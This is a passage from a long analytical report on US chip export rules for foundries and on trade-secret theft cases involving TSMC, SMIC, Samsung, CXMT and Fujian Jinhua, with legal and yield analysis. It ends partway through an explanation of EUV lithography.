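Before 2025, a foundry mostly had to rely on what its customer said a chip could do. Under US guidance, it was supposed to be suspicious of products with both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. An order for bare logic dies contains no HBM, so it might not arouse suspicion even if someone planned to add the memory later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why foundries found this hard to police. Contracts may forbid a foundry to analyze a customer's design file, and a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. A foundry may therefore have the complete layout of an AI accelerator without knowing what it is. The rule instead relies on the process node and the number of transistors, which are easier to check.

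Under the rule, which foundries had to follow from January 31, 2025, a logic chip is presumed to be a restricted data-center chip if it is made at 16/14nm or below or has non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. The foundry needs a license to ship such a chip anywhere in the world unless it can overcome the presumption. The table lists the original ways to do so and whether each would have been available for an order like Sophgo's.

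| Way to overcome the presumption | Condition | Ascend dies ordered by Sophgo |
|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | The US government has vetted the company; the first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Google's parent, Alphabet | No; companies based in China cannot qualify |
| Authorized designer | Based in Taiwan or one of a set of mostly allied countries, with no Chinese parent; the foundry reports its orders to the US every quarter | No, for the same reason |
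| Packaging by the foundry | The foundry packages the chip outside China and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors | No; the die alone exceeds the limit |
| Packaging by an approved company | One of 24 listed companies, including Amkor, ASE and Samsung, makes the same attestation | No, for the same reason |

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. It applies to the whole package, so splitting a design into smaller dies doesn't avoid it if the dies are packaged together.

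Under the rule, a die's transistor count is its area multiplied by the density its process allows. The Ascend 910B die covers about 666 mm², and TSMC's 7nm process fits roughly 91 million transistors per square millimeter. The die therefore counts as having about 61 billion transistors, twice the limit. TSMC would have had to refuse the order or apply for a license, even if it had believed everything Sophgo told it.

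### Remaining gaps

The rule moves much of the trust from unknown customers to approved ones. CSIS warns that money might tempt an approved designer to order chips for Huawei, and that Huawei might try Samsung or Intel instead of TSMC. An approved company that did this would risk its own access to advanced foundries, but Bitmain's dependence on TSMC was also supposed to make Sophgo an unlikely front for Huawei.

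Authorized designers receive less scrutiny because they can qualify by location and reporting before the US government has vetted them. The rule was due to tighten in April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed this to December 31. From then on, a company will keep the status for only 180 days after applying for approval. Until then, a company in an eligible country can still order as an authorized designer if it can hide a Chinese owner from the foundry's checks.

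Smaller chips that aren't AI accelerators can also help Huawei if TSMC makes them, because that leaves more of SMIC's capacity for Ascend dies. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei used shell companies to have server processors and networking chips made at TSMC, some on the more advanced 5nm process. They offer no teardown as clear as the one that exposed the 910B, and Huawei may have obtained some of these chips before the rule. Lawful orders also free capacity at SMIC, which doesn't have to supply Oppo and Xiaomi because TSMC makes their phone chips.

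Enforcement has been another weakness. In August 2026 a member of the House of Representatives was still asking the government to enforce the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. In November the US tightened the rule by limiting the packaging routes for designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where they or their parent companies are based, Morrison Foerster explains. 이형두 (2026) writes in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the aim is to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell companies in other countries, and also describes worries that Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies will lose business.

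TSMC responded within days. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it will halt some work at 16nm and below for Chinese customers unless they obtain US licenses. Most Chinese designers will be limited to its 28nm and 40nm processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. A front company based in China would now find it much harder to repeat what Sophgo allegedly did, so the remaining risk is mostly from companies that appear to have no connection to China.

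## Process secrets taken from TSMC

TSMC's manufacturing knowledge is in its process recipe and its engineers' heads, so Huawei did not get it with the dies it obtained. Prosecutors in Taiwan have recently brought two cases against people accused of copying parts of the recipe. The accused allegedly meant to help a Japanese supplier of factory machines in one case and to help start a company in China in the other.

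### The 2nm case

Chen Li-ming worked on yield at TSMC's Fab 12, then moved to the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chip-factory equipment, sells etching machines, which carve patterns into a wafer. Chen wanted TSMC to choose these machines for mass production at 2nm.

From the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, Chen, a former TSMC engineer, repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential files on the etching equipment TSMC used for 2nm, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). He photographed the files so that Tokyo Electron could evaluate and improve its machines. Domino Theory reports that in August 2023, at TSMC's headquarters, an engineer named Wu Ping-chun opened a file on his work laptop for Chen to photograph. Chen photographed files again in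 May 2025 at the home of another engineer, Ko Yi-ping.

A third engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, used an unsuspecting colleague's password and sent Chen Li-ming pictures of files on TSMC's 14-angstrom (1.4nm) process, which is due to enter production in 2028. Some reports, including Focus Taiwan's *3 men, Tokyo Electron Taiwan indicted over new TSMC trade secret theft* (2026), refer to 14nm, a process more than ten years old, but the court's ruling refers to angstroms. The confusion probably comes from the files' legal category, which covers processes below 14nm.

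TSMC noticed abnormal access to confidential files, investigated, and filed a complaint on July 8, 2025. Its systems record who opens which document and when. *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* (章, 2026) cites press reports that an alert flagged unusually regular page-turning, and that café camera footage then showed Chen Li-ming photographing a laptop screen. The case became public in August, when Fortune (2025) reported six arrests.

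Prosecutors charged Chen Li-ming, Wu and Ko that month with stealing trade secrets and taking national core technology for use abroad. They charged Tokyo Electron's subsidiary in December, then Chen Wei-chieh and Lu Yi-yin, a Tokyo Electron employee, in January 2026. The court ruled on April 27, and the Supreme Court rejected the two engineers' appeals on July 30, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*.

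| Defendant | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Former TSMC engineer, then at Tokyo Electron Taiwan | 10 years; final |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC engineer | 6 years; final |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC engineer | 3 years; final |
| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC engineer | 2 years; final |
| Lu Yi-yin | Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee who deleted photographs of the files | 10 months, suspended; appeal still pending in July |
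| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Chen Li-ming's employer | NT$150 million fine ($4.8 million), suspended if it pays NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury |

Bruyas (2026) explains in *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* that Wu and Ko received shorter sentences because they confessed and obtained TSMC's written forgiveness. Chen Wei-chieh neither confessed nor obtained forgiveness. Another TSMC engineer, surnamed Liao, also supplied information but avoided prosecution. Prosecutors found no intent to use his material abroad, so they could charge him only if TSMC filed a complaint, and it didn't. 章 thinks Liao had probably cooperated.

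The files could help Tokyo Electron because it already had the machines and the engineers to improve them. It could learn what TSMC expected from one group of steps without having the rest of the recipe. Timing also mattered because a factory is slow to replace a machine once it has approved it for a step. There is no public evidence that Tokyo Electron won any orders because of the information.

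An advanced etching machine costs several million dollars, so the subsidiary's penalty was roughly the price of one of the many machines a large factory needs. Tokyo Electron denied that it or its subsidiary was involved as an organization, and prosecutors charged the subsidiary only with failing to supervise Chen Li-ming.

TSMC told the court that its secrets had gone no further than Tokyo Electron and the subsidiary. But Tokyo Electron also supplies Samsung and Intel. If it had used TSMC's data to improve a machine, TSMC's rivals could have benefited by buying that machine, without seeing the files.

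### The July 2026 indictment

On July 20, 2026, Taiwan brought its first case over an alleged attempt to take national core technology to China. The defendant is a former TSMC deputy manager, also surnamed Chen. Prosecutors want a seven-year sentence.

Investigators found the case against the former TSMC manager while investigating Ding Xiaohu, a Hong Kong resident who they believe was recruiting agents in Taiwan for a branch of the Chinese military. Hsieh and Kao (2026) report in *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* that Ding allegedly recruited the manager through an intermediary. Between May 2023 and February 2024, the two men allegedly planned a company in China called China Semiconductor Materials Analysis Co. (CSMAC). The manager drafted the "Blue Ocean Project," a plan to bring Taiwanese chip engineers to work there.

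Prosecutors accuse him of copying 21 TSMC documents and taking them home to show Chinese investors and technical advisers how much he knew. Liu reports in *Ex-TSMC worker indicted for alleged trade secret theft* that the documents concern manufacturing processes and materials. Prosecutors say TSMC noticed irregularities and recovered every copy before any technology reached China. They closed the case against Ding because he died during the investigation.

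Prosecutors charged only one person. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (Chen, 2026) reported four indictments. But Taiwan's Central News Agency, citing the prosecutors' press release in *台積電副理涉關鍵技術意圖外流中國 起訴求刑7年* (謝, 2026), mentions one, as do Hsieh and Kao. The figure of four may have come from the three suspects and one witness whom investigators questioned.

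On July 22 the court ordered the manager held for another three months, according to CNA's *涉取得關鍵技術意圖外流中國 台積電前副理續羈押* (2026). The 2nm case took eight months from indictment to verdict. At the same pace, this one would reach a verdict around March 2027.

A materials-analysis company examines wafers and chips to find out why some fail. It needs microscopes and experienced staff but no chip factory, so it is a cheap way to use process knowledge. Several factories can also share one laboratory. If the allegations are true, the documents were meant to convince investors that their holder had valuable knowledge, much like Linwei Ding's slides about Google's computing platform. The recruits would probably have been worth more to China's chip industry than the 21 documents.

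### What Taiwan's law protects

A 2022 amendment to Taiwan's 1987 National Security Act added offences covering "national core key technologies" (曾 and 黃, 2025, *台灣國家安全法與國家核心關鍵技術*). The offences took effect in December 2023, when the government published its first list of these technologies. The item relevant to TSMC covers chip manufacturing below 14nm and the key gases, chemicals and equipment for it.

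Prosecutors can also use the older Trade Secrets Act, which covers any commercially valuable secret that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Together the two laws create four levels of offence.

| Offence | Law | Prison term | Possible fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a trade secret | Trade Secrets Act | Up to 5 years | NT$1–10 million |
| Taking one to use outside Taiwan | Trade Secrets Act | 1–10 years | NT$3–50 million |
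| Taking core technology to use outside Taiwan | National Security Act | 3–10 years | NT$5–50 million |
| Taking core technology for a foreign state, China, or a body either controls | National Security Act | 5–12 years | NT$5–100 million |

"Outside Taiwan" includes mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. Courts can exceed the maximum fine if the offender gained more than that amount from the crime. They can also sentence people who confess to less than the minimum prison term, which is how Ko received two years.

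The 2nm defendants did not face the most serious charge because Tokyo Electron is a private company. Intending the secrets for use in Japan was enough for a lesser charge. *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (謝, 2026) reports that the court convicted Wu of one offence under each law. That fits the dates, since his August 2023 meeting came before the new offences took effect.

Employers are also liable unless they did all they could to prevent the crime. Tokyo Electron's subsidiary had general rules and warnings, but prosecutors found no evidence of specific measures to enforce them. A company that hires from a competitor or a customer therefore has reason to check what new employees bring with them.

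### What a process recipe contains

Each of the hundreds of steps in a process recipe has its own settings. For etching, these include the gas mix and flow, chamber pressure, electrical power, wafer temperature and duration. Other files set limits for the measurements engineers take between steps and explain what to do when a result drifts.

An order from another TSMC case, the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court's *刑事裁定 114年度刑營秘聲字第2號*, gives some idea of what the company considers secret. It lists the materials and thicknesses of protective layers, the ingredients and settings for cleaning solutions, and quality figures for individual plants. A rival could test a cleaning solution within days. From the quality figures, it would learn how well TSMC's plants perform but not how to match them.

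Even with a complete set of files, a thief would have a lot of work left, because small errors add up over hundreds of steps. Suppose TSMC's process had 500 steps and each one ruined 0.1% of the dies. About 61% of the dies would survive. If each step in the thief's version were slightly worse and ruined 0.3%, only about 22% would survive.

The settings are also specific to individual machines. Two etching machines of the same model can give slightly different results with the same settings because their parts have worn differently or gas reaches them through different pipes. Engineers have to adjust each machine until its results match those of the others. A thief whose factory uses another manufacturer's machines can't copy the settings directly, though the files still show what result each step should produce.

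Raising yield takes long trial and error. Some mistakes appear only when a finished chip fails, three to four months after work on the wafer began, and engineers then have to work out which step caused the failure. They save time by testing parts of the process separately, but a factory that had to solve such problems one at a time could solve only three or four a year. Knowing in advance how TSMC solved four of them might save at least a year.

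Much of this knowledge is never written down. An experienced engineer may recognize a failing pump from a pattern of defects, or know that a promising material caused trouble two years earlier. Recipe files record the settings that worked, but often not the reasons for them or earlier failures.

Even companies that have all the files struggle to move a manufacturing process to a new plant. Intel's "Copy Exactly!" policy requires new plants to reproduce the original plant's settings, machines and even piping. GlobalFoundries licensed Samsung's 14nm process in April 2014 and had Samsung's help setting it up, but AMD didn't sell graphics cards with chips made that way until about two years later. In 2023, TSMC delayed its first Arizona plant by about a year, citing a shortage of skilled workers to install equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. A thief wouldn't have that kind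 of help.

### TSMC against SMIC

SMIC, the foundry that now makes Huawei's chips, has faced accusations of copying TSMC almost since its founding in 2000. TSMC sued SMIC in California in 2003, alleging that it had hired more than 100 TSMC employees and asked some of them to bring secrets. SMIC settled in 2005 for $175 million without admitting wrongdoing.

TSMC sued again in 2006, alleging that SMIC had broken the settlement and was still using TSMC's technology. In 2009 a jury found that SMIC had misused 61 of the 65 trade secrets in dispute. SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million and to give TSMC about 8% of its shares and the right to buy roughly 2% more. SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, resigned.

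The $375 million in cash from the two settlements is the closest thing in these cases to a price for stolen process knowledge, though it also reflects the cost and risk of further lawsuits. Even with that knowledge, SMIC didn't stay close to TSMC in manufacturing technology for long.

| Process node | TSMC production | SMIC production | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90nm | 2004 | 2006 | 2 years |
| 28nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
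| 16/14nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7nm | 2018 | 2021 | 3 years |

The dates are approximate, and production start dates don't indicate volume or yield. Still, SMIC fell further behind TSMC in the decade after the alleged thefts. Whatever SMIC took applied to the processes of the early 2000s, while TSMC kept developing new ones. The old files also contained little about the new materials and new type of transistor used in later processes.

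### Liang Mong-song and the hiring of engineers

The gap stopped growing after SMIC hired Liang Mong-song, a former senior research director at TSMC. Liang left TSMC in 2009 after 17 years. According to 章, he received shares worth NT$46 million (about $1.5 million) in return for not working for a competitor for two years. He joined Samsung when that period ended.

TSMC argued in court that Liang couldn't do his new job without using its secrets, even if he didn't want to reveal them. The courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, and 章 knows of no other Taiwanese case in which this argument has succeeded. By then Samsung had started making 14nm chips, around half a year before TSMC's comparable 16nm process. Liang may have helped Samsung start first, but it already had its own research program and thousands of engineers, so nobody can say how much of the lead was due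 to him.

Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC in October 2017. SMIC began 14nm production two years later and shipped its first known 7nm chips in 2021. In a December 2020 resignation letter, which he later withdrew, Liang wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had developed five generations of technology, from 28nm to 7nm, in about three years, and that this usually takes ten years or more. The production dates support the claim that SMIC sped up, although Liang was arguing for his own importance.

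Hiring Liang cost far less than the lawsuits. SMIC's report for 2020 lists about $1.5 million in pay for him and a home worth 22.5 million yuan (about $3.4 million).

### Would a thief have to steal the whole factory?

SMIC reached 7nm with its own buildings and staff, and without the EUV machines that TSMC uses for its newest processes. The claim, sometimes made in the industry, that nobody could copy TSMC without stealing the whole factory is therefore too strong. When TechInsights took apart one of SMIC's first 7nm chips in 2022, it called the process a close copy of TSMC's. TSMC had also made its first 7nm chips without EUV, so SMIC knew that the method could work.

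But recruits from TSMC could apply what they knew at SMIC because it already had a working factory. Until the US put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it could buy most of the same machines as TSMC, and their makers sent engineers to install and maintain them. SMIC also had almost 20 years of production experience, steady government support and customers whose orders gave it practice.

In 2020 Nikkei reported that Hongxin Semiconductor (HSMC), a startup in Wuhan, and a related company had each hired more than 50 engineers and managers with experience at TSMC, some for at least twice their old pay. HSMC's chief executive, Chiang Shang-yi, had run TSMC's research. Even with this expertise, HSMC ran out of money before it finished its factory, and it dismissed its staff in 2021 without having produced a commercial chip.

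SMIC's first 7nm chips were also much easier to make than AI accelerators. The one that TechInsights examined was a cryptocurrency-mining chip of about 20 mm². With one fatal defect per square centimeter, the yield formula gives 82% for a chip that small but only 0.03% for an 800 mm² accelerator. SMIC could therefore sell mining chips made with a process that had far too many defects for large AI chips. It needed several more years to make Huawei's accelerators in quantity.

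A little process knowledge can be very valuable to a foundry in SMIC's position. SMIC's reported yield on Huawei's best accelerators rose from about 20% to nearly 40% in the year to early 2025. If stolen documents or new recruits had brought that improvement forward by six months, while SMIC was using 5,000 wafers a month for Ascend dies, it would have gained 16 working dies per wafer at 80 dies per wafer, or 480,000 in all. That would be enough for 240,000 Ascend 910Cs at two dies each, before packaging losses and if Huawei had the memory for them.

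TSMC's 2nm files would help SMIC less than these figures suggest. The files describe a newer type of transistor and a process that uses EUV machines to print the finest layers. SMIC could use some of the information about materials, cleaning and measurement, but it would probably gain more from a full account of how TSMC raised its yield at 7nm or 5nm. Those secrets are years older and may be easier to steal if a company protects only its newest process.

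Intel has EUV machines and its own advanced process, so it could use 2nm knowledge much sooner. In November 2025 TSMC sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice president who had retired in July and joined Intel in October. Lo had worked at Intel for 18 years before his 21 years at TSMC. He allegedly took dozens of boxes of notes on TSMC's 2nm technology when he left, according to press reports. TSMC said he had asked research staff for briefings on future processes after moving to a job that gave him no authority over those staff. It also said he had told its general counsel that he was going to an academic institution.

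Intel said it had no reason to believe the allegations had merit. Taiwanese prosecutors were still investigating in April 2026. 章 points out that the US government owns about 10% of Intel, so if Lo did take core technology to the company, prosecutors might be able to charge him with the most serious offence, which carries up to 12 years in prison.

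## Stolen memory recipes at Fujian Jinhua and CXMT

The Chinese memory makers Fujian Jinhua and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) both started in 2016 and were later accused of benefiting from recipes stolen from foreign rivals. Jinhua halted production in 2019. CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. AI accelerators use HBM, which manufacturers build by stacking DRAM chips, so both companies could have mattered to China's supply of accelerators.

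Process knowledge matters even more in memory than in logic. A DRAM chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor and repeats the same cell billions of times, so the circuit is fairly simple but the capacitors are very hard to make. The leading memory makers design and manufacture their own chips. Industry standards fix how a chip connects to the rest of a computer, so a newcomer with a working recipe can sell to a rival's customers without an outstanding design or any software of its own.

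### Micron's files, UMC and Jinhua

Jinhua, a state-owned company in Fujian province, had $5.6 billion in planned investment but no manufacturing process of its own, so it hired the Taiwanese foundry United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) to develop one. UMC recruited people from the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, the American memory maker. *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2026) reports that one of them downloaded about 900 confidential documents just before resigning and kept them on a USB drive and in a personal cloud account. UMC then tried to use the information in its project with Jinhua.

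Micron sued Jinhua and UMC in December 2017. In October 2018 the US put Jinhua on its Entity List, which restricted its purchases of American machines, parts and software. The official reason was that cheap chips from Jinhua could bankrupt American companies that supply the military. Days later the Justice Department announced criminal charges against both companies and valued the stolen secrets at up to $8.75 billion.

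The ban came when Jinhua was about to start volume production. American toolmakers recalled their engineers from the factory, and UMC suspended the partnership. By early 2019, about 200 of the 300 engineers UMC had sent were back in Taiwan, and Jinhua reportedly stopped production that March. The machines Jinhua already had were not enough, because a factory can't skip a step when it lacks the machine for it. New machines also need spare parts and engineers who know them well.

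In the criminal case, prosecutors proved less than they had alleged. In October 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to receiving and possessing one trade secret stolen from Micron, paid a $60 million fine and agreed to help prosecutors, who dropped the more serious charges against it. Jinhua pleaded not guilty. In February 2024, after a trial without a jury, Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua because prosecutors had not presented enough evidence. The acquittal came more than five years after the ban and did not lift it.

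Neither the $8.75 billion nor the fine measures what the files were worth to Jinhua, which never got far enough to learn whether it could make good chips in volume with UMC's process. Jinhua survived, and in late 2024 it was selling DDR4, an older type of DRAM, at steep discounts, according to market reports.

### Twelve pages from Samsung

Samsung spent five years and 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) developing its 18nm DRAM process. *Ten ex-Samsung employees arrested for leaking 10nm-class memory tech to China* (Shaik, 2025) reports that Samsung began mass production in February 2016, before any other company. The industry calls any process from 10 to 19nm "10nm-class", so some reports describe the stolen technology as 10nm.

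South Korean prosecutors say that a Samsung researcher named Park copied the core of this process by hand in September 2016, before leaving for CXMT. Park copied from the Process Recipe Plan, which lists about 600 steps with the machines and conditions for each. *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* (Diep, 2025) reports that handwriting analysis led prosecutors to Park. The notes filled 12 pages, at about 50 steps a page, which left room for only a line or so per step. That is enough to record the order of the steps, the type of machine and perhaps a few important settings, but an engineer would need far more detail to run every machine.

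The most detailed account of what CXMT did with the notes comes from a defendant named Jeon, who worked at Samsung for 28 years, estimated the cost of factory equipment there, and then took charge of equipment investment at CXMT. In August 2026, Jeon told an appeal court that CXMT had no research facilities when it started and that its leaders planned from the beginning to use Samsung's recipe, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM*. In September, Jeon testified that CXMT's first attempt at an 18nm recipe was poor, but that after Park arrived, the company quickly completed a recipe of 615 steps and hardly changed their order again (채, 2026, *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*).

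In 2018 CXMT bought all the machines for its planned output in a single order worth 1.5 trillion won (about $1.4 billion at the time). Jeon testified that no company would take that risk without a recipe it knew would work, and that the order left no doubt that the recipe was Samsung's. If so, the notes helped CXMT decide what equipment to buy as well as how to run its factory, because a buyer can use a list of steps and machines to work out how many machines of each kind a production line needs.

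Jeon's confession may be unreliable, because Jeon denied the charges throughout the first trial and confessed only on appeal, when a confession might shorten the sentence. The certainty about the 2018 order is also an inference. Most of the other defendants say that they knew of no stolen recipe and that former Samsung engineers developed the process from their combined experience and memory. But Diep reports that CXMT's material matched Samsung's by 98.2%. Engineers would struggle to get that close from memory, but how strongly the figure suggests copying depends on what investigators compared, since two recipes can have almost the same steps in the same order and still use different settings.

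Even by the prosecutors' account, CXMT had years of work left. It had to adjust the process to its own machines and test the results, Yang reported for Reuters in December 2025, and it reached production only in 2023. In June 2020 it allegedly obtained more DRAM technology from SK Hynix through a subcontractor, which suggests that it needed more than Samsung's recipe. CXMT took about seven years even with the notes, compared with five for Samsung, although it started from nothing and lacked Samsung's decades of experience.

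### The Korean prosecutions

On December 23, 2025, prosecutors in Seoul announced that they had charged ten people, five of them in custody, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict Former Samsung Executive and Others for Leaking ‘K-Semiconductor’ Technology*. They had charged some of the ten earlier that year. The case against Kim, a former Samsung department head, began in 2023.

| Person | Accusation | Outcome by September 2026 |
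|---|---|---|
| Kim, CXMT's first head of development | Leaking documents on seven key processes, and drawings of a supplier's machines | Guilty; 6 years 4 months and a fine of 200 million won |
| Jeon, equipment investment | Conspiring to leak and use Samsung's recipe | Guilty; 7 years at first trial; confessed on appeal |
| CXMT's second head of development and two colleagues | Using Samsung's recipe to develop the 18nm process | Charged in October 2025; no verdict reported |
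| The rest of the ten | Taking part in that work | No verdicts reported |
| Park | Copying the recipe | In China; subject of an Interpol notice |

An appeal court cut Kim's sentence from seven years to six, partly because Kim had taken the Chinese job to support a family after failing to find work in Korea. In January 2026 the Supreme Court sent the case back, ruling that acquiring, disclosing and using a trade secret are separate crimes, according to Asia Business Daily's *Use and Acquisition/Disclosure of Trade Secrets Constitute Separate Offenses*. The retrial in April added four months, according to Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Technology Leak to China*.

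Financial News' *Is Stealing Technology the End of It?* (2026) reports that the drawings in Kim's case came from Eugene Technology, a Korean company whose machines deposit thin films on wafers. The drawings leaked in 2022, the year the US began to restrict sales of advanced memory tools to China, so a Chinese memory maker might now lack the tools to make DRAM as well as the recipe.

Prosecutors have charged individuals in these cases, not CXMT. The company declined to comment on the December charges. It did not immediately respond after Jeon's conviction, according to Yang (2026) in *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm*.

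CXMT paid Jeon about 2.9 billion won ($2 million) over six years. The three developers charged in October earned three to five times their Samsung salaries, according to Chen and Hsiao's *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT*. Even if all ten defendants had received 3 billion won each, near the top of the reported range, the total would be less than 2% of what Samsung spent on the process. The salaries also paid for years of skilled work, not just the recipe.

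Prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won (about $3.6 billion) in sales in 2024, and that the total damage will reach tens of trillions of won. They based the 2024 figure on changes in global market share. But SK Hynix was also taking business from Samsung at the time, helped by its lead in HBM, so a fall in Samsung's share doesn't show how much CXMT took.

The estimate also looks high compared with CXMT's revenue, which was about 24 billion yuan (roughly 4.6 trillion won) in 2024, according to its share prospectus. Samsung could in principle have lost more than that if cheap Chinese chips pushed prices down. But some of CXMT's customers would otherwise have bought from SK Hynix or Micron, and CXMT might have reached 18nm a few years later without the recipe. The theft accounts only for sales that CXMT would otherwise have made later or not at all. Those must be smaller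 than its total sales, and nobody can observe them directly.

### CXMT's output since 2019

CXMT was selling DRAM before 2023. Son and colleagues report that it announced a 19nm product in 2019 and that the research firm Omdia gave it 1% of the DRAM market in 2022. So prosecutors seem to mean the 18nm generation when they call CXMT's 2023 production the first of its kind in China. Omdia put CXMT's share at 7.6% by the first quarter of 2026. Another firm, Counterpoint, put it at 10% of revenue in the second quarter, according to *1조6000억 삼성 기술 中으로…산업스파이는 ‘간첩’일까* (박, 2026).

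SMIC fell further behind TSMC in the decade after it allegedly took TSMC's secrets, but CXMT has kept catching up. *S.Korean investors reportedly eye Samsung, SK Hynix as CXMT takes global lead* (Tao, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that CXMT said in August 2026 it had started mass production of LPDDR6, a new standard of memory for phones, before any foreign competitor. Being first with one product does not put CXMT ahead in manufacturing overall. Still, a recipe from 2016 could not have taken it this far, so CXMT must have learned to improve its processes itself or found newer help.

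HBM is the product that matters most for AI accelerators, and prosecutors say the Samsung technology laid the groundwork for CXMT's version. This is plausible for the memory dies, which require a good DRAM process. But the recipe for ordinary DRAM doesn't cover running thousands of vertical connections through each die, grinding the dies thin and bonding them in a stack. If each of eight layers has a 99% chance of surviving these steps, about 92% of the stacks work, but at 95% only about 66% do.

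TechSpot reports that CXMT began volume production of HBM2, an older generation, in 2024. Press reports in 2025 said it planned to start volume production of HBM3 in 2026, four years after SK Hynix. 박 cites industry estimates that Chinese companies are about three years behind Korean ones in DRAM and HBM, depending on the product. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. That is enough for 250,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, at eight stacks each, before packaging losses.

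Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's AI chip production, so if Samsung's recipe helped CXMT make HBM even a year sooner, it may have increased China's supply of accelerators more than a stolen GPU design would have.

### Did the machines make the difference?

In 2018 both companies were equipping their first factories. CXMT placed its 1.5 trillion won order that year, while the US cut Jinhua off from American machines. This contrast is the best evidence in either case that a stolen recipe is worth little without the tools to use it, though the two companies also differed in other ways.

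| | Fujian Jinhua | CXMT |
|---|---|---|
| Early funding | $5.6 billion planned, from national and provincial governments | 2.6 trillion won (about $1.8 billion) from local government |
| Source of its process | UMC, under contract | Its own staff, many of them hired abroad |
| Lawful know-how | UMC's experience, mostly in logic chips | Patents and technical files from Qimonda |
| Main US limits on its tools | Entity List, October 2018 | Controls on advanced memory tools, October 2022 |
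| State of its factory when they came | Close to starting production | Already selling DRAM |

Losing UMC may have hurt Jinhua almost as much as losing the machines. UMC's engineers were developing the process, and most of them went home. CXMT employed its own engineers, so no partner could withdraw them. If Jinhua had kept its suppliers but lost UMC, it might still have failed, or at least taken many more years.

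Not all of CXMT's progress can have come from Samsung's recipe, because it also had a lot of lawful help. It acquired patents that came from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT's chief executive said in 2019 that the company had also obtained more than 10 million Qimonda documents. These covered much older processes than Samsung's 18nm one, but a new company could still learn from them how DRAM works and why earlier designs had failed. According to Son and colleagues, CXMT also hired former employees of Qimonda, Infineon, Micron and Taiwanese memory makers.

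Money explains less of the early difference between the two companies, since Jinhua's announced budget was larger than CXMT's first investment. It mattered more later, because CXMT's backers kept funding its expansion while it lost more than 30 billion yuan (over $4 billion) from 2022 to 2024. Few private thieves could have waited that long for a profit.

The timing of the bans probably matters more than any of these differences except the loss of UMC. Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese company that makes flash memory for storage, already had a working factory when the US put it on the Entity List in December 2022. It kept producing and later expanded, partly with Chinese machines. A ban does much more damage to a company still waiting for its first full set of tools. CXMT was past that stage by the time the US restricted advanced memory tools, and at the end of 2025 it was still not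 on the Entity List.

The US had a chance to act against Jinhua because the theft was discovered early. Micron went to court less than two years after its files were taken. In Samsung's case, investigators did not find photographs of the recipe until 2022, six years after Park allegedly copied it, when they searched a server in the Eugene Technology case. By then CXMT had its machines, and its engineers had knowledge that no court could take back. Son and colleagues want Korean courts to be able to forbid the use of suspected stolen technology before prosecutors bring charges. Such an order could deter a Korean supplier from helping, but it would have little effect on CXMT's factory in Hefei.

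Memory know-how still appears to have a market. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted a former senior engineer at Nanya Technology, a Taiwanese DRAM maker, for secretly filming confidential information, allegedly to get a well-paid job in China, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026). Nanya is much smaller and less technologically advanced than Samsung, but a memory maker doesn't have to be a market leader to have secrets worth stealing. A Chinese factory that already has the machines it needs could use a better way to perform even a few steps.

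## ASML's lithography machines and China's attempt to build its own

CXMT could use Samsung's recipe because foreign toolmakers were still willing to sell it machines. But no company in China can buy an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. ASML, the only maker, says it has never sold one to a Chinese customer. China is trying to build its own with former ASML engineers and second-hand parts.

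### How an EUV machine works

A lithography machine projects a shrunken image of a mask onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. A simple formula gives the finest lines it can print in one exposure:

**half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture**

The half-pitch is the width of one line when the lines and the gaps between them are equally wide. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on how well the factory controls the process, and can't go below 0.25. The best older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and have an aperture of 1.35, so the smallest half-pitch they can print is about 36 nanometers. A standard EUV machine uses 13.5-nanometer light and has an aperture of 0.33, which lowers the limit to about 10 nanometers.

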